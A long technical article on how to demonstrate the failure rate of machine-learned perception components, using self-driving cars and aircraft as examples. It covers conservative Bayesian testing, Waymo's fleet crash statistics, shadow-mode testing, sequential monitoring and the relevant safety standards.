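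$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{1}{b-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

For θ = 0.75 and c = 0.95, the fraction inside the logarithm is (0.95 × 0.25)/(0.05 × 0.75) = 6.33. Its logarithm is 1.846, and dividing by 0.00009 gives about 20,500 tests. The next table shows the number of tests for other prior beliefs in 10⁻⁵.

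| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁵ | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ | Chance that a detector at 10⁻⁴ passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 32,700 | 4% |
| 56% | 30,000 | 5% |
| 75% | 20,500 | 13% |
| 90% | 8,300 | 44% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

The prior saves tests only if the assessor starts with more than about 56% confidence. If the prior belief is mistaken, a detector that only just misses the target passes the shorter test 13% of the time instead of 5%, as the last column shows. Classical confidence is based on how often the test procedure errs, whereas Bayesian confidence is how strongly an assessor with these prior beliefs should believe that the detector meets the target.

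The saving also disappears as the target approaches the stated belief. For a target of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same assessor needs about 185,000 tests, more than the 150,000 needed without a prior. For any target below 10⁻⁵, no number of tests is enough, because the worst prior has the favourable 75% of its probability at exactly 10⁻⁵.

### What one failure costs

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). American drivers caused 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving car must cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe, according to the classical calculation published by the RAND Corporation. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million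 miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

Failures during testing add much more to the amount of testing needed under the worst prior. To allow for them, the assessor has to state a second belief, a lower bound on the failure probability. Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. Without this bound, the worst prior puts all the weight of the favourable belief on a failure probability of zero. A single failure then rules out zero, and no number of later successes can restore that weight.

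For the stop-sign detector with 75% prior confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 20,500 tests to about 134,000 if the floor is 10⁻⁹, and to about 203,000 if it is 10⁻¹². The classical requirement rises only from 30,000 to 47,400. Oddly, because the analysis always uses the worst case, evidence that the detector cannot be extremely good reduces the number of tests needed after a failure.

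Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a related problem in which the assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into several ranges and states a belief about each. The goal is a given probability that the next m demands will all succeed, which in one example is 99% for the next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 test demands if none fails, or 9,229 if one does. The conservative version divides the same prior at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and keeps only the total belief in each of the three ranges. It requires 46,861 test demands if none fails, or 52,320 if one does.

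If the upper dividing line is at 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead, a single failure makes the goal unreachable. The worst prior puts the belief in the lowest range at a failure probability of zero, which the failure rules out, and can put the belief in the middle range at its upper end, 0.0003. That value remains possible however many successes follow, and it gives a 0.9997⁴⁶ = 98.6% chance of 46 successes in a row, short of the required 99%.

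Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this result is too cautious, because the prior beliefs are too weak to rule it out. But the required number of demands jumps from 52,320 to infinity when somebody moves a line, so it depends more on those beliefs than on the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, also warn that a prior chosen as the worst for one measure of reliability can give optimistic results for another.

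### Why a long failure-free run can lower confidence

These calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this assumption by using Klotz's model of bursts with an unknown burst length. They ask for the assessor's belief φ that successive tests are positively correlated. The worst prior then takes φ out of the unfavourable 25% and assigns it to perfect correlation, under which a component fails either every test or none. After n failure-free tests, the confidence in the target is approximately

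$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta-\phi)(1-b)^n+\phi(1-b)}.$$

The last term does not shrink as n grows. The following table uses the same beliefs as before, except that in the last column the assessor is 75% confident that the software is perfect, so ε is 0 instead of 10⁻⁵.

| Failure-free tests | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, software may be perfect |
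|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With a doubt of 1%, confidence peaks at about 97.5% and then falls sharply. With a doubt of 5%, it peaks at about 90%, so the team can never reach 95% by running more tests of this kind.

The collapse happens because even a good detector would be unlikely to pass a million tests without a failure. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, it would fail ten times on average. The remaining explanation is that the tests were unlikely to reveal failures. They may all be easy in the same way, for instance because every recording comes from the same sunny streets, or the oracle that judges the outputs may miss failures.

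The two-point prior rules out the possibility that the detector's failure probability is far below 10⁻⁵. Salako and Zhao prove that confidence also falls to zero, though more slowly, with smooth priors that allow any failure probability above zero. For the assessor who began with 63% confidence in the target, a 5% doubt leaves about 17% confidence after a million tests.

The team therefore has to examine the tests themselves, for example by inserting known misses to check that the oracle catches them. A real failure during testing also helps, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao find that a run with a few failures can support more confidence than one with none, but only if the run is very long. Their model links each test only to the one before it, so it cannot represent a weakness that returns every winter.

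### Could a learned component be perfect?

Confidence in the last column of the table does not collapse, because perfect software is certain to pass any number of tests. It levels off at 0.75/(0.75 + 0.01), or 98.7%, and only other evidence can remove the remaining doubt. Salako and Zhao consider the possibility of perfect software reasonable for a nuclear protection system simple enough to contain no faults. They do not extend it to driving software that relies on machine learning.

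Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose a limited version for neural networks. They divide the generalization error into three parts:

- The **Bayes error** is the error of the best possible classifier. It is above zero when the input does not settle the right answer, for example when two people label the same image differently.
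- The **approximation error** is the additional error of the best network with the chosen architecture.
- The **estimation error** is the additional error of the network that training actually produced.

A "possibly perfect" network would have no approximation or estimation error, so its failure probability would equal the Bayes error. If that error is above zero, confidence could still collapse in the long run, but this would matter little if the error were tiny. With a Bayes error of 10⁻⁸, for example, the decline would begin only after tens of millions of tests.

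It is harder to justify any belief that the other two errors are zero. Zhao and colleagues point to research on training that finds the global optimum, but a network can reach the lowest possible error on its training data and still fail on new inputs, as the networks that memorized random labels did. Perfection is more plausible for the aircraft collision-avoidance network with its table of exceptions, because engineers can check the two together on every input.

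### When the record omits the type of failure

Operational records can also mislead an assessor by leaving out details. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a self-driving car's monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. Some logs distinguish these two kinds of failure, while others record only the total.

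Ignoring failure types makes no difference if there are no failures, but after one failure it can hide the fact that no number of further successes would be enough. Suppose the assessor has set a floor for a monitor's total failure probability but not for each type of failure. If the log records one failure without its type, enough further successes restore the lost confidence. If it records a missed danger, the worst-case prior can assume that a good monitor fails only by intervening needlessly. The miss then rules out the possibility that the monitor is good, and confidence stays at zero however many successes follow. An assessor who ignores the types therefore gets an optimistic answer, even though the method is designed to be cautious.

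A separate floor for each type of failure makes recovery possible again. In one case with a very long failure-free record, however, recovery still takes about a thousand times as many additional successes as in the calculation that ignores types. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split of the failures and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two misses, two needless interventions, or one of each.

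Engineers cannot always determine what happened from a more detailed log. If the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened without the braking, so engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation. The analysis treats the resulting labels as correct, although they depend on the simulation.

### Where could a prior for a learned component come from?

The floor is easier to defend. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison in which 16 pedestrian detectors all made errors across six datasets. The 75% confidence in 10⁻⁵ is much harder to justify, because 10⁻⁵ is a stricter claim than the 10⁻⁴ it is supposed to help prove.

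One source of prior knowledge is the record of similar systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of these systems that met the goal after extensive use. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), two successes out of two would justify a starting confidence of 75%. But by the rule of three, showing that one earlier detector achieved 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 failure-free approaches, so two take about 600,000. That would save only about 9,500 tests on the third detector. This approach makes sense if the earlier cars have already collected the data and the new detector is comparable.

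Formal verification could also supply prior knowledge. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a tool proves that the network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a known one. If these verified regions cover all but a share ε of real use, the failure probability is at most ε, provided that the tool is correct and the right answer never changes within a region. θ is then the assessor's confidence that both conditions hold. The inputs in the example lie along a single line, so the regions can cover almost all of them. But a photograph of a new approach will hardly ever match an old one closely enough, pixel by pixel, to fall inside a verified region.

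It is unclear whether good data and a careful development process could justify the prior instead. Zhao and colleagues hope to link each stage of development to a reduction in one of the three errors, but they call a quantitative link an open challenge and expect to need expert judgement and past experience. Formal methods for questioning experts, which nuclear risk assessors have used, can make such judgements transparent, but they cannot supply a missing link between the data or the process and the failure rate. The six speech recognition models had the same data and development process and differed only in their random seed, yet they performed very differently on other recordings. A prior based on data and process alone would have to be wide enough to cover all six.

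The case is stronger when a simple conventional system backs up the learned one, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by established methods, and Zhao and colleagues offer it as a basis for their 90%. But the resulting prior applies to the whole car and gives no information about how often the detector fails. Even with such backups, they say that justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars is an unsolved problem.

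The team may also want to use the evidence for an older version of the component. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose first version has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million more, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The requirement is so high because the assessor's strong prior belief was about the old version, and it applies to the new one only if that version is no worse. For a retrained network, the claim that it is no worse needs its own evidence, since retraining can introduce failures on images the old network got right. A carmaker without such evidence can start from a weaker prior and build confidence by releasing a few cars first.

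## Can data from the field confirm the estimate?

The first released cars approach stop signs in the weather and traffic their owners drive in, so estimating that fleet's reliability from its own data doesn't require assuming that the test inputs resemble the field inputs.

But field data have problems that a good test set doesn't. The images have no labels. Failures can go unnoticed, because a car that misses a stop sign at an empty junction usually drives through without incident. Carmakers also update the software while they collect the data, so the miles come from several versions of the detector.

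### 275 million miles without a death

The RAND figure of 275 million miles without a death comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to the US death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before the cars go on sale, that they are safe with regard to deaths and injuries.

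### The largest fleet record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in that calculation. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the next table are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals come from the exact Poisson formula, assuming the human rate is known.

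| Crashes involving | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The data are sufficient for a conclusive comparison in all three categories, but not for deaths alone, which Waymo does not report separately because it has driven too few miles. The national rate implies about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate.

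Results for single cities can also be weak evidence. Waymo's table shows 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

Most objections concern the human baseline, which includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern driver assistance. The age of the cars seems to matter little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Waymo knows of no public data good enough for such a comparison with sober drivers or professional taxi drivers.

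The crash counts also need adjusting. Drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury count. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the other two categories, which probably favours the human drivers. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks cases without a report as unknown. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction in that category from 95% to 90%.

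These objections cast more doubt on the size of the advantage than on its existence. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, the human rate would have to be 6.6 times too high to cancel the advantage for serious crashes, and 4.8 times too high for all injuries. It is less clear where else the result applies, because the comparison leaves out motorways and the five areas get little or no snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

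The record also pools many software versions. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the next three months added about 51 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes and, at the national rate, 0.6 deaths. A version used for three months can therefore provide useful evidence about serious injuries, but almost none about deaths.

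### Why a safe car need not have a reliable detector

A crash record measures the whole vehicle. Let λ_fail be the detector's failure rate, q the chance that a failure leads to a crash, and λ_other the rate of crashes with other causes. Then

$$\lambda_{\text{crash}}=q\,\lambda_{\text{fail}}+\lambda_{\text{other}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_{\text{fail}}\le\frac{\lambda_{\text{crash}}}{q}.$$

Waymo's three serious crashes amount to 0.011 per million miles. There could be at most 0.11 perception failures per million miles if one in ten led to such a crash, or 110 if only one in 10,000 did. The crash record does not show this fraction, q, which depends on the other sensors, the planning software, how quickly other drivers react, and the remote help that human staff give Waymo's cars in unusual situations.

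For a stop-sign detector, q might be close to zero. If the car's map lists every stop sign, the car can stop at all of them even if the detector misses every one. That car's good crash record would be no evidence that a car with the same detector but no such map will stop.

Crashes can also have little to do with perception. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) were rear-end collisions, and the count does not separate those in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

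### Running the detector without control

A carmaker can measure the detector itself by running it in shadow mode. The detector receives the same images as the system or person in control, and the car records its outputs without acting on them. Herd and colleagues describe these outputs as "safe probes", because a wrong one cannot affect safety. Cars with human drivers can collect data on millions of approaches this way before the detector controls the brakes.

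Shadow mode also makes labelling easier. Salako and Muhammad explain that later recordings can show what the right decision was, provided that the decision did not affect what happened next. A shadow detector meets this condition because its outputs do not control the car. If it misses a sign at 60 metres, the sign will still appear much larger in the image at 10 metres, and the driver will probably stop. Software can pick out the approaches where the detector disagrees with the later images or with the driver, and people then label only those.

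This check misses a failure when whatever would reveal it fails too. For example, a branch can hide a sign from both the camera and the driver for the whole approach, and then nobody learns that the sign was there. If the checks catch only a share d of the failures, a detector with failure probability p has probability (1 − dp)ⁿ of showing no noticed failure in n approaches. The zero-failure test therefore needs about 3/(dp) approaches. For a target of 10⁻⁴ and d = 0.5, that is 60,000 approaches, compared with 30,000 if the checks caught every failure. Measuring d requires a sample of failures that the checks did not select, and at this failure rate, finding 20 of them would mean labeling about 200,000 random approaches.

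If the cars store their images, the team can run later versions of the detector on the same approaches. The recordings then become a reused test set, and the results need the usual correction for adaptive choices. Shadow mode works less well for a component that plans the car's route or speed, because the recordings do not show how other road users would have reacted to its decisions.

### Comparing sensors without knowing the truth

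Engineers can estimate miss rates without labels by comparing the detections of several sensors on the same car. Suppose a camera and a radar miss objects independently and report no phantoms. The camera finds 900 objects, the radar finds 800, and 720 of these are the same objects. The radar found 720 of the camera's 900, so its detection rate is 80%. The camera found 720 of the radar's 800, so its rate is 90%. This gives an estimate of 1,000 objects in total, of which both sensors missed 20. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

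The result depends entirely on the two detectors' misses being independent. In the nuScenes comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector found 46.4% of the labelled objects, the LiDAR detector found 60.2%, and both found 37.8%. Without the labels, this method would estimate the camera's miss rate at 37% instead of the true 54%, and the LiDAR's at 19% instead of 40%. Both estimates are too low because the detectors missed many of the same objects.

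Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, tested a more elaborate Bayesian method on real data from five sensors with overlapping views. They compared its estimates with labels from people and from a high-resolution LiDAR, and the two agreed only in order of magnitude. Agreement that rough could be enough to notice that a sensor has become much worse, but not to decide whether it misses one or three objects in 1,000.

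### Releasing cars in stages

Somebody still has to decide how many cars to release before any field record exists. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how quickly a fleet can grow if each accident-free period is to justify the next. They ask for a high probability that the next stretch of driving will be free of accidents, which takes much less evidence than proving a low accident rate.

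Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a probability θ that the system is safe enough for accidents to be negligible over the period in question. The method assumes the worst about the remaining 1 − θ. After a distance T without an accident, the probability of driving a further kT without one is at least

$$\min_{0\le u\le1}\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)\,u^{k+1}}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,u},$$

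where u is the chance that an unsafe system would have got through the first T. A very dangerous system would already have had an accident, and a slightly unsafe one will probably get through the next stretch as well. The worst case lies in between. For θ = 0.8 and k = 3, it is a system that has an accident about once in every 2T, and the formula gives 90%.

An assessor who starts with 80% confidence and wants a 90% chance of no accident can let the fleet drive a further three times the distance it has already driven. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, one test car drives for a month, which allows three more car-months, so three cars drive in the second month. The four car-months driven by then would allow 12 more, and nine cars drive in the third month. After these 13 car-months, the nine cars can drive for another 39 car-months, or 4.3 months each.

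There is no earlier driving to justify the first month, so only the prior belief limits its risk of an accident. That risk can be as high as 20%, twice what the assessor accepts later. Estimated on the first day, the risk for the whole programme is also at most about 20%, because almost all of it comes from the possibility that the system is unsafe. The next table shows how much prior confidence the method requires.

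| Further driving, as a multiple of past driving | For a 90% chance of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Small steps need much less prior confidence than large ones. In the last row, the assessor must already believe nearly everything the field data are supposed to show.

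A growing fleet covers the distance justified by its accident-free record sooner. With k = 5, one accident-free year justifies five more for a fleet of constant size. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, so the year justifies only √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 more years. If the factory doubles its output after five accident-free years, the further period those years justify drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

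In this model, a single accident removes all confidence in the system. Bishop and colleagues consider that reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a car that should have fewer than one accident per 100 million kilometres. The method stops working once the fleet is so large that even a safe system will have accidents. It also requires that the system and its use stay the same, unless the team can show that a change did not reduce safety. For a learned component that engineers retrain every few months, this condition is the hardest to meet. Test drives in summer also do not justify a release in winter, because the driving conditions are different.

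### How soon would a fleet notice that the estimate was wrong?

A carmaker that monitors its fleet will want to check the failure count every day, but an ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if it is run once. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tests several ways of detecting a change, measured the effect of repeated testing on data from the evaluation of language models. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 67% to 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

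Sequential tests avoid this problem. The classic one is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes for monitoring the side effects of drugs. Let λ₀ be the target failure rate, T the distance or number of approaches so far, and x the number of failures. To detect a rate ten times the target, the team calculates

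$$M=10^{x}\,e^{-9\lambda_0T}.$$

M is the probability of the record at ten times the target rate, divided by its probability at the target rate. Each failure multiplies M by 10, and driving without failures slowly reduces it. If the true rate is at the target, the expected value of M stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses the same inequality. If the team raises an alarm when M reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks.

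One failure can raise M only to 10, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A second failure triggers it if it occurs before T reaches 0.18/λ₀, and a third does if it occurs before T reaches 0.43/λ₀. If the true rate is ten times the target, the alarm comes when T reaches 0.27/λ₀ on average. The table converts this into time for 1,000 cars that each pass five stop signs a day, and for a taxi fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly the scale that Waymo reports.

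| Fleet | Target rate | Average driving before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars | 0.002 failures per approach | 140 approaches | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 cars | 10⁻⁴ failures per approach | 2,700 approaches | 13 hours |
| 1,000 cars | 10⁻⁶ failures per approach | 270,000 approaches | 55 days |
| Taxi fleet | Serious crashes at the human rate | 1.3 million miles | 2 days |
| Taxi fleet | Deaths at the US rate | 25 million miles | 6 weeks |

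In every row, an average of 2.7 failures happen before the alarm. In the last row, that is nearly three deaths, so a carmaker would do better to monitor less serious events as well. Failure rates closer to the target take much longer to detect. A test for twice the target rate needs roughly 8/λ₀, which for deaths is about three and a half years.

These times assume that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only one in ten, a detector that fails ten times too often appears to be exactly on target, and the alarm will probably never sound. A team that knows the share d of failures that people notice can set the target for noticed failures to dλ₀, but the wait is then 1/d times as long.

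A long good record can also delay the alarm if an update later makes the detector worse. After a distance of 1/λ₀ without a failure, M has fallen to about 0.0001, and it takes four failures in quick succession to bring it back to 1. One remedy, described by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, is to start a new test at every time step and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. The team can then limit only how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one.

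Podkopaev and Ramdas also designed a test for components whose error rate before release is itself uncertain. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error rate in the field exceeds an upper bound on the error rate in the original test data by more than a tolerance. The field bound stays valid under continuous monitoring, even if conditions drift. Harmless changes in the inputs rarely set off the alarm, because the test measures errors, not differences between images. The test needs correct labels for some field inputs, though they may arrive late.

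The definition of a failure must stay the same throughout. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives an example from aircraft taxiing, in which engineers relax a safety function so that it switches off the learned perception only after a larger deviation from the correct position. They must still count failures using the original limit, or the count will hide the growing risk.

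The guarantee against false alarms also doesn't hold if failures come in bursts, since three missed signs on one snowy street can set off an alarm meant for three independent failures. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), one family of sequential detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every threshold tested, because the data did not meet the assumptions behind the guarantee. The paper recommends running the alarm on data known to have no problems and publishing how often it goes off.

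## What do safety standards and regulators accept as evidence?

A maker has to convince an assessor or a regulator that its evidence is good enough before it can sell its cars or aircraft widely. Most safety standards require both test results and records of how the developers worked. The best-known text for converting a failure rate directly into an amount of testing is an annex of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems.

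### The table in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Annex D of its seventh part covers software that already exists, and shows how long it must have run without a failure to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table from the 2010 edition, which the National Academies still cited in 2025:

| Level | Failure probability per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% / 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% / 99% |
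|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 / 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million / 460 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million / 46 million |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million / 4.6 million |

(Daniels and Tudor print 460,000 hours for the last entry. That must be a misprint, since 99% confidence cannot take fewer hours than 95%.)

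The numbers come from applying the zero-failure bound to the stricter end of each range. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, which is enough to enter SIL 4, would take about 30,000 demands at 95% confidence, but the annex's figure is 300,000.

The stop-sign detector belongs in the per-hour column, because the columns for demands apply only to functions that act rarely, and a car meets five stop signs an hour. Its target of 0.002 failures per approach therefore amounts to 0.01 failures an hour, a thousand times the upper limit for SIL 1. In the columns for demands, the same target would count as SIL 2.

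Annex D is informative, so its advice is not binding, and its numbers depend on prerequisites in Clauses D.2.1 and D.2.3. Daniels and Tudor list the conditions for any such claim: the software must not change while the record accumulates, the operational profile must be identical, and failures must be noticed and recorded. The claim covers only the tested version on the same hardware, and the count restarts after any failure. The detector that missed 100 of 100,000 signs therefore has no record to enter in the table, although the exact binomial bound puts its failure probability at no more than 0.0012 with 95% confidence.

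Daniels and Tudor doubt that most software meets such conditions. They report strong lobbying by industry to admit software that was not developed to any standard, provided that its service history is long enough. A history that spans several versions and many kinds of customer would violate at least two of the conditions. Every retraining of a learned component would restart its service history.

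### Validation targets for cars

Carmakers use ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector missing a sign in low sun. The carmaker first states an acceptance criterion, which represents the absence of unreasonable risk for the whole vehicle. It then sets a validation target, a value used to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion.

Suppose a carmaker decides to allow at most one crash from missed stop signs per 10 million hours of driving, and estimates that one unflagged miss in 1,000 leads to a crash. The detector can then be allowed at most one unflagged miss per 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, a suitable validation target is 30,000 hours, or 150,000 approaches, without an unflagged miss. Whether meeting that target shows that the crash limit is met depends as much on the one-in-1,000 estimate as on the test driving.

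Clause C.6.3.2 of the standard gives an example of such a statistical argument. Patel and Jung point out that the example assumes a single environment and does not cover others. If the carmaker collected its 30,000 hours in dry weather, the example offers no guidance about rain. ISO/PAS 8800, the companion specification for artificial intelligence, partly fills this gap. It requires developers to identify when a component meets its safety requirements for only part of the input space and to report this to the team developing the surrounding system. That team could then restrict the car to dry weather or add a radar.

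Patel and Jung propose a stricter rule that counts a target met in one condition as evidence for another only after a test in that other condition. Under their rule, developers would also have to report how many independent recordings the test used.

### Generalization bounds for aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for generalization bounds in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). Under objective LM-04, "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds", and under LM-14 the applicant should verify them using the test data.

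EASA notes that bounds on the gap between training error and true error are often too large for large models such as neural networks, unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. For example, the paper's formula based on VC dimension allows a gap of up to 55 percentage points for a model with a VC dimension of 100,000 and a million training images.

Until sharper bounds exist, EASA suggests computing one from a large separate test set, so that the bound doesn't depend on the network's complexity. This is sensible, but it makes verifying the bound under LM-14 largely redundant unless the applicant keeps a second test set, because the same data would both produce the bound and verify it. Whichever method the applicant uses, LM-09 requires it to feed the measured test performance back into the safety assessment.

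EASA also anticipates rules for the test set. For safety-related uses, the set should share no data point with the training or validation data, and ideally consist of real recordings. If developers retrain after a poor result, they may need a new test set. Taken literally, the rule about shared data points is weaker than the one for cars in ISO/PAS 8800, which lists near-copies such as neighbouring video frames as a lack of independence. Two neighbouring frames are different data points, so EASA's rule would allow one in the training data and the other in the test set. An EASA applicant has to exclude such pairs through its own data quality requirements.

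Objective LM-11 comes closest to addressing underspecification. It calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, and EASA mentions random starting weights as one possible source of instability. The objective does not specify how many networks the applicant should train or how much they may differ.

None of this is binding law. A formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications on trustworthiness that EASA wrote in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not replied to them in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. This draft extends the guidance to reinforcement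 learning and to operations without a person present.

### A joint standard for both sides of the Atlantic

Manufacturers want one set of evidence that both European and American regulators accept. The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States have set up a joint working group, WG-114/G-34, to write a standard for that evidence. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the draft, ED-324/ARP6983. The draft sets out a development process for learned components, from requirements and data management to training, verification and installation in the aircraft.

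The group had scheduled the first edition for mid-2026, but Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming in August 2026. It will cover only assurance levels C and D, which apply to less critical equipment. The group has not agreed on guidance for the two most critical levels, A and B, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at those levels.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and evaluation of the finished model too little. It has told industry that it wants applicants to specify and demonstrate properties including the expected error in use, a statistical level of confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

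One approved example is a small neural network, built by Collins Aerospace, that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a level D function for the trial. It described the network's design and operating conditions, the origin of its training data and its test results, and the FAA then agreed to a method of compliance based on this kind of evidence. Because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion, we can infer little from this case about what the FAA would require of a detector that controls the brakes.

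### A proposal to certify a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to judge the finished system by its failure rate. They argue that the AI Act requires documentation of risk management (Article 9) and of accuracy and robustness (Article 15), but specifies neither an acceptable failure rate nor a way to demonstrate one. Under their proposal, a public authority first fixes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the system must withstand. The developer then tests the system with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA:

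1. Draw random images of one category, such as pedestrians, and keep those the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each, for instance with glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise.
3. For each copy, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
4. Check that these scores follow a normal curve, if necessary after a transformation, and calculate from the curve how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
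5. Average the results over all images and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total is no higher than the authority's limit.

The tools don't need access to the network's internals, so an independent body can repeat the test, including after an update. If the scores are not normally distributed, the developer has to narrow the range of variations or check every variation, which is impractical for large networks.

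However, the procedure measures how well correct answers withstand small disturbances, not the probability of failure in use, because it first discards every image that the network gets wrong. If a detector misses all snow-covered signs, the procedure discards those images, and the detector can still get a perfect score on the rest.

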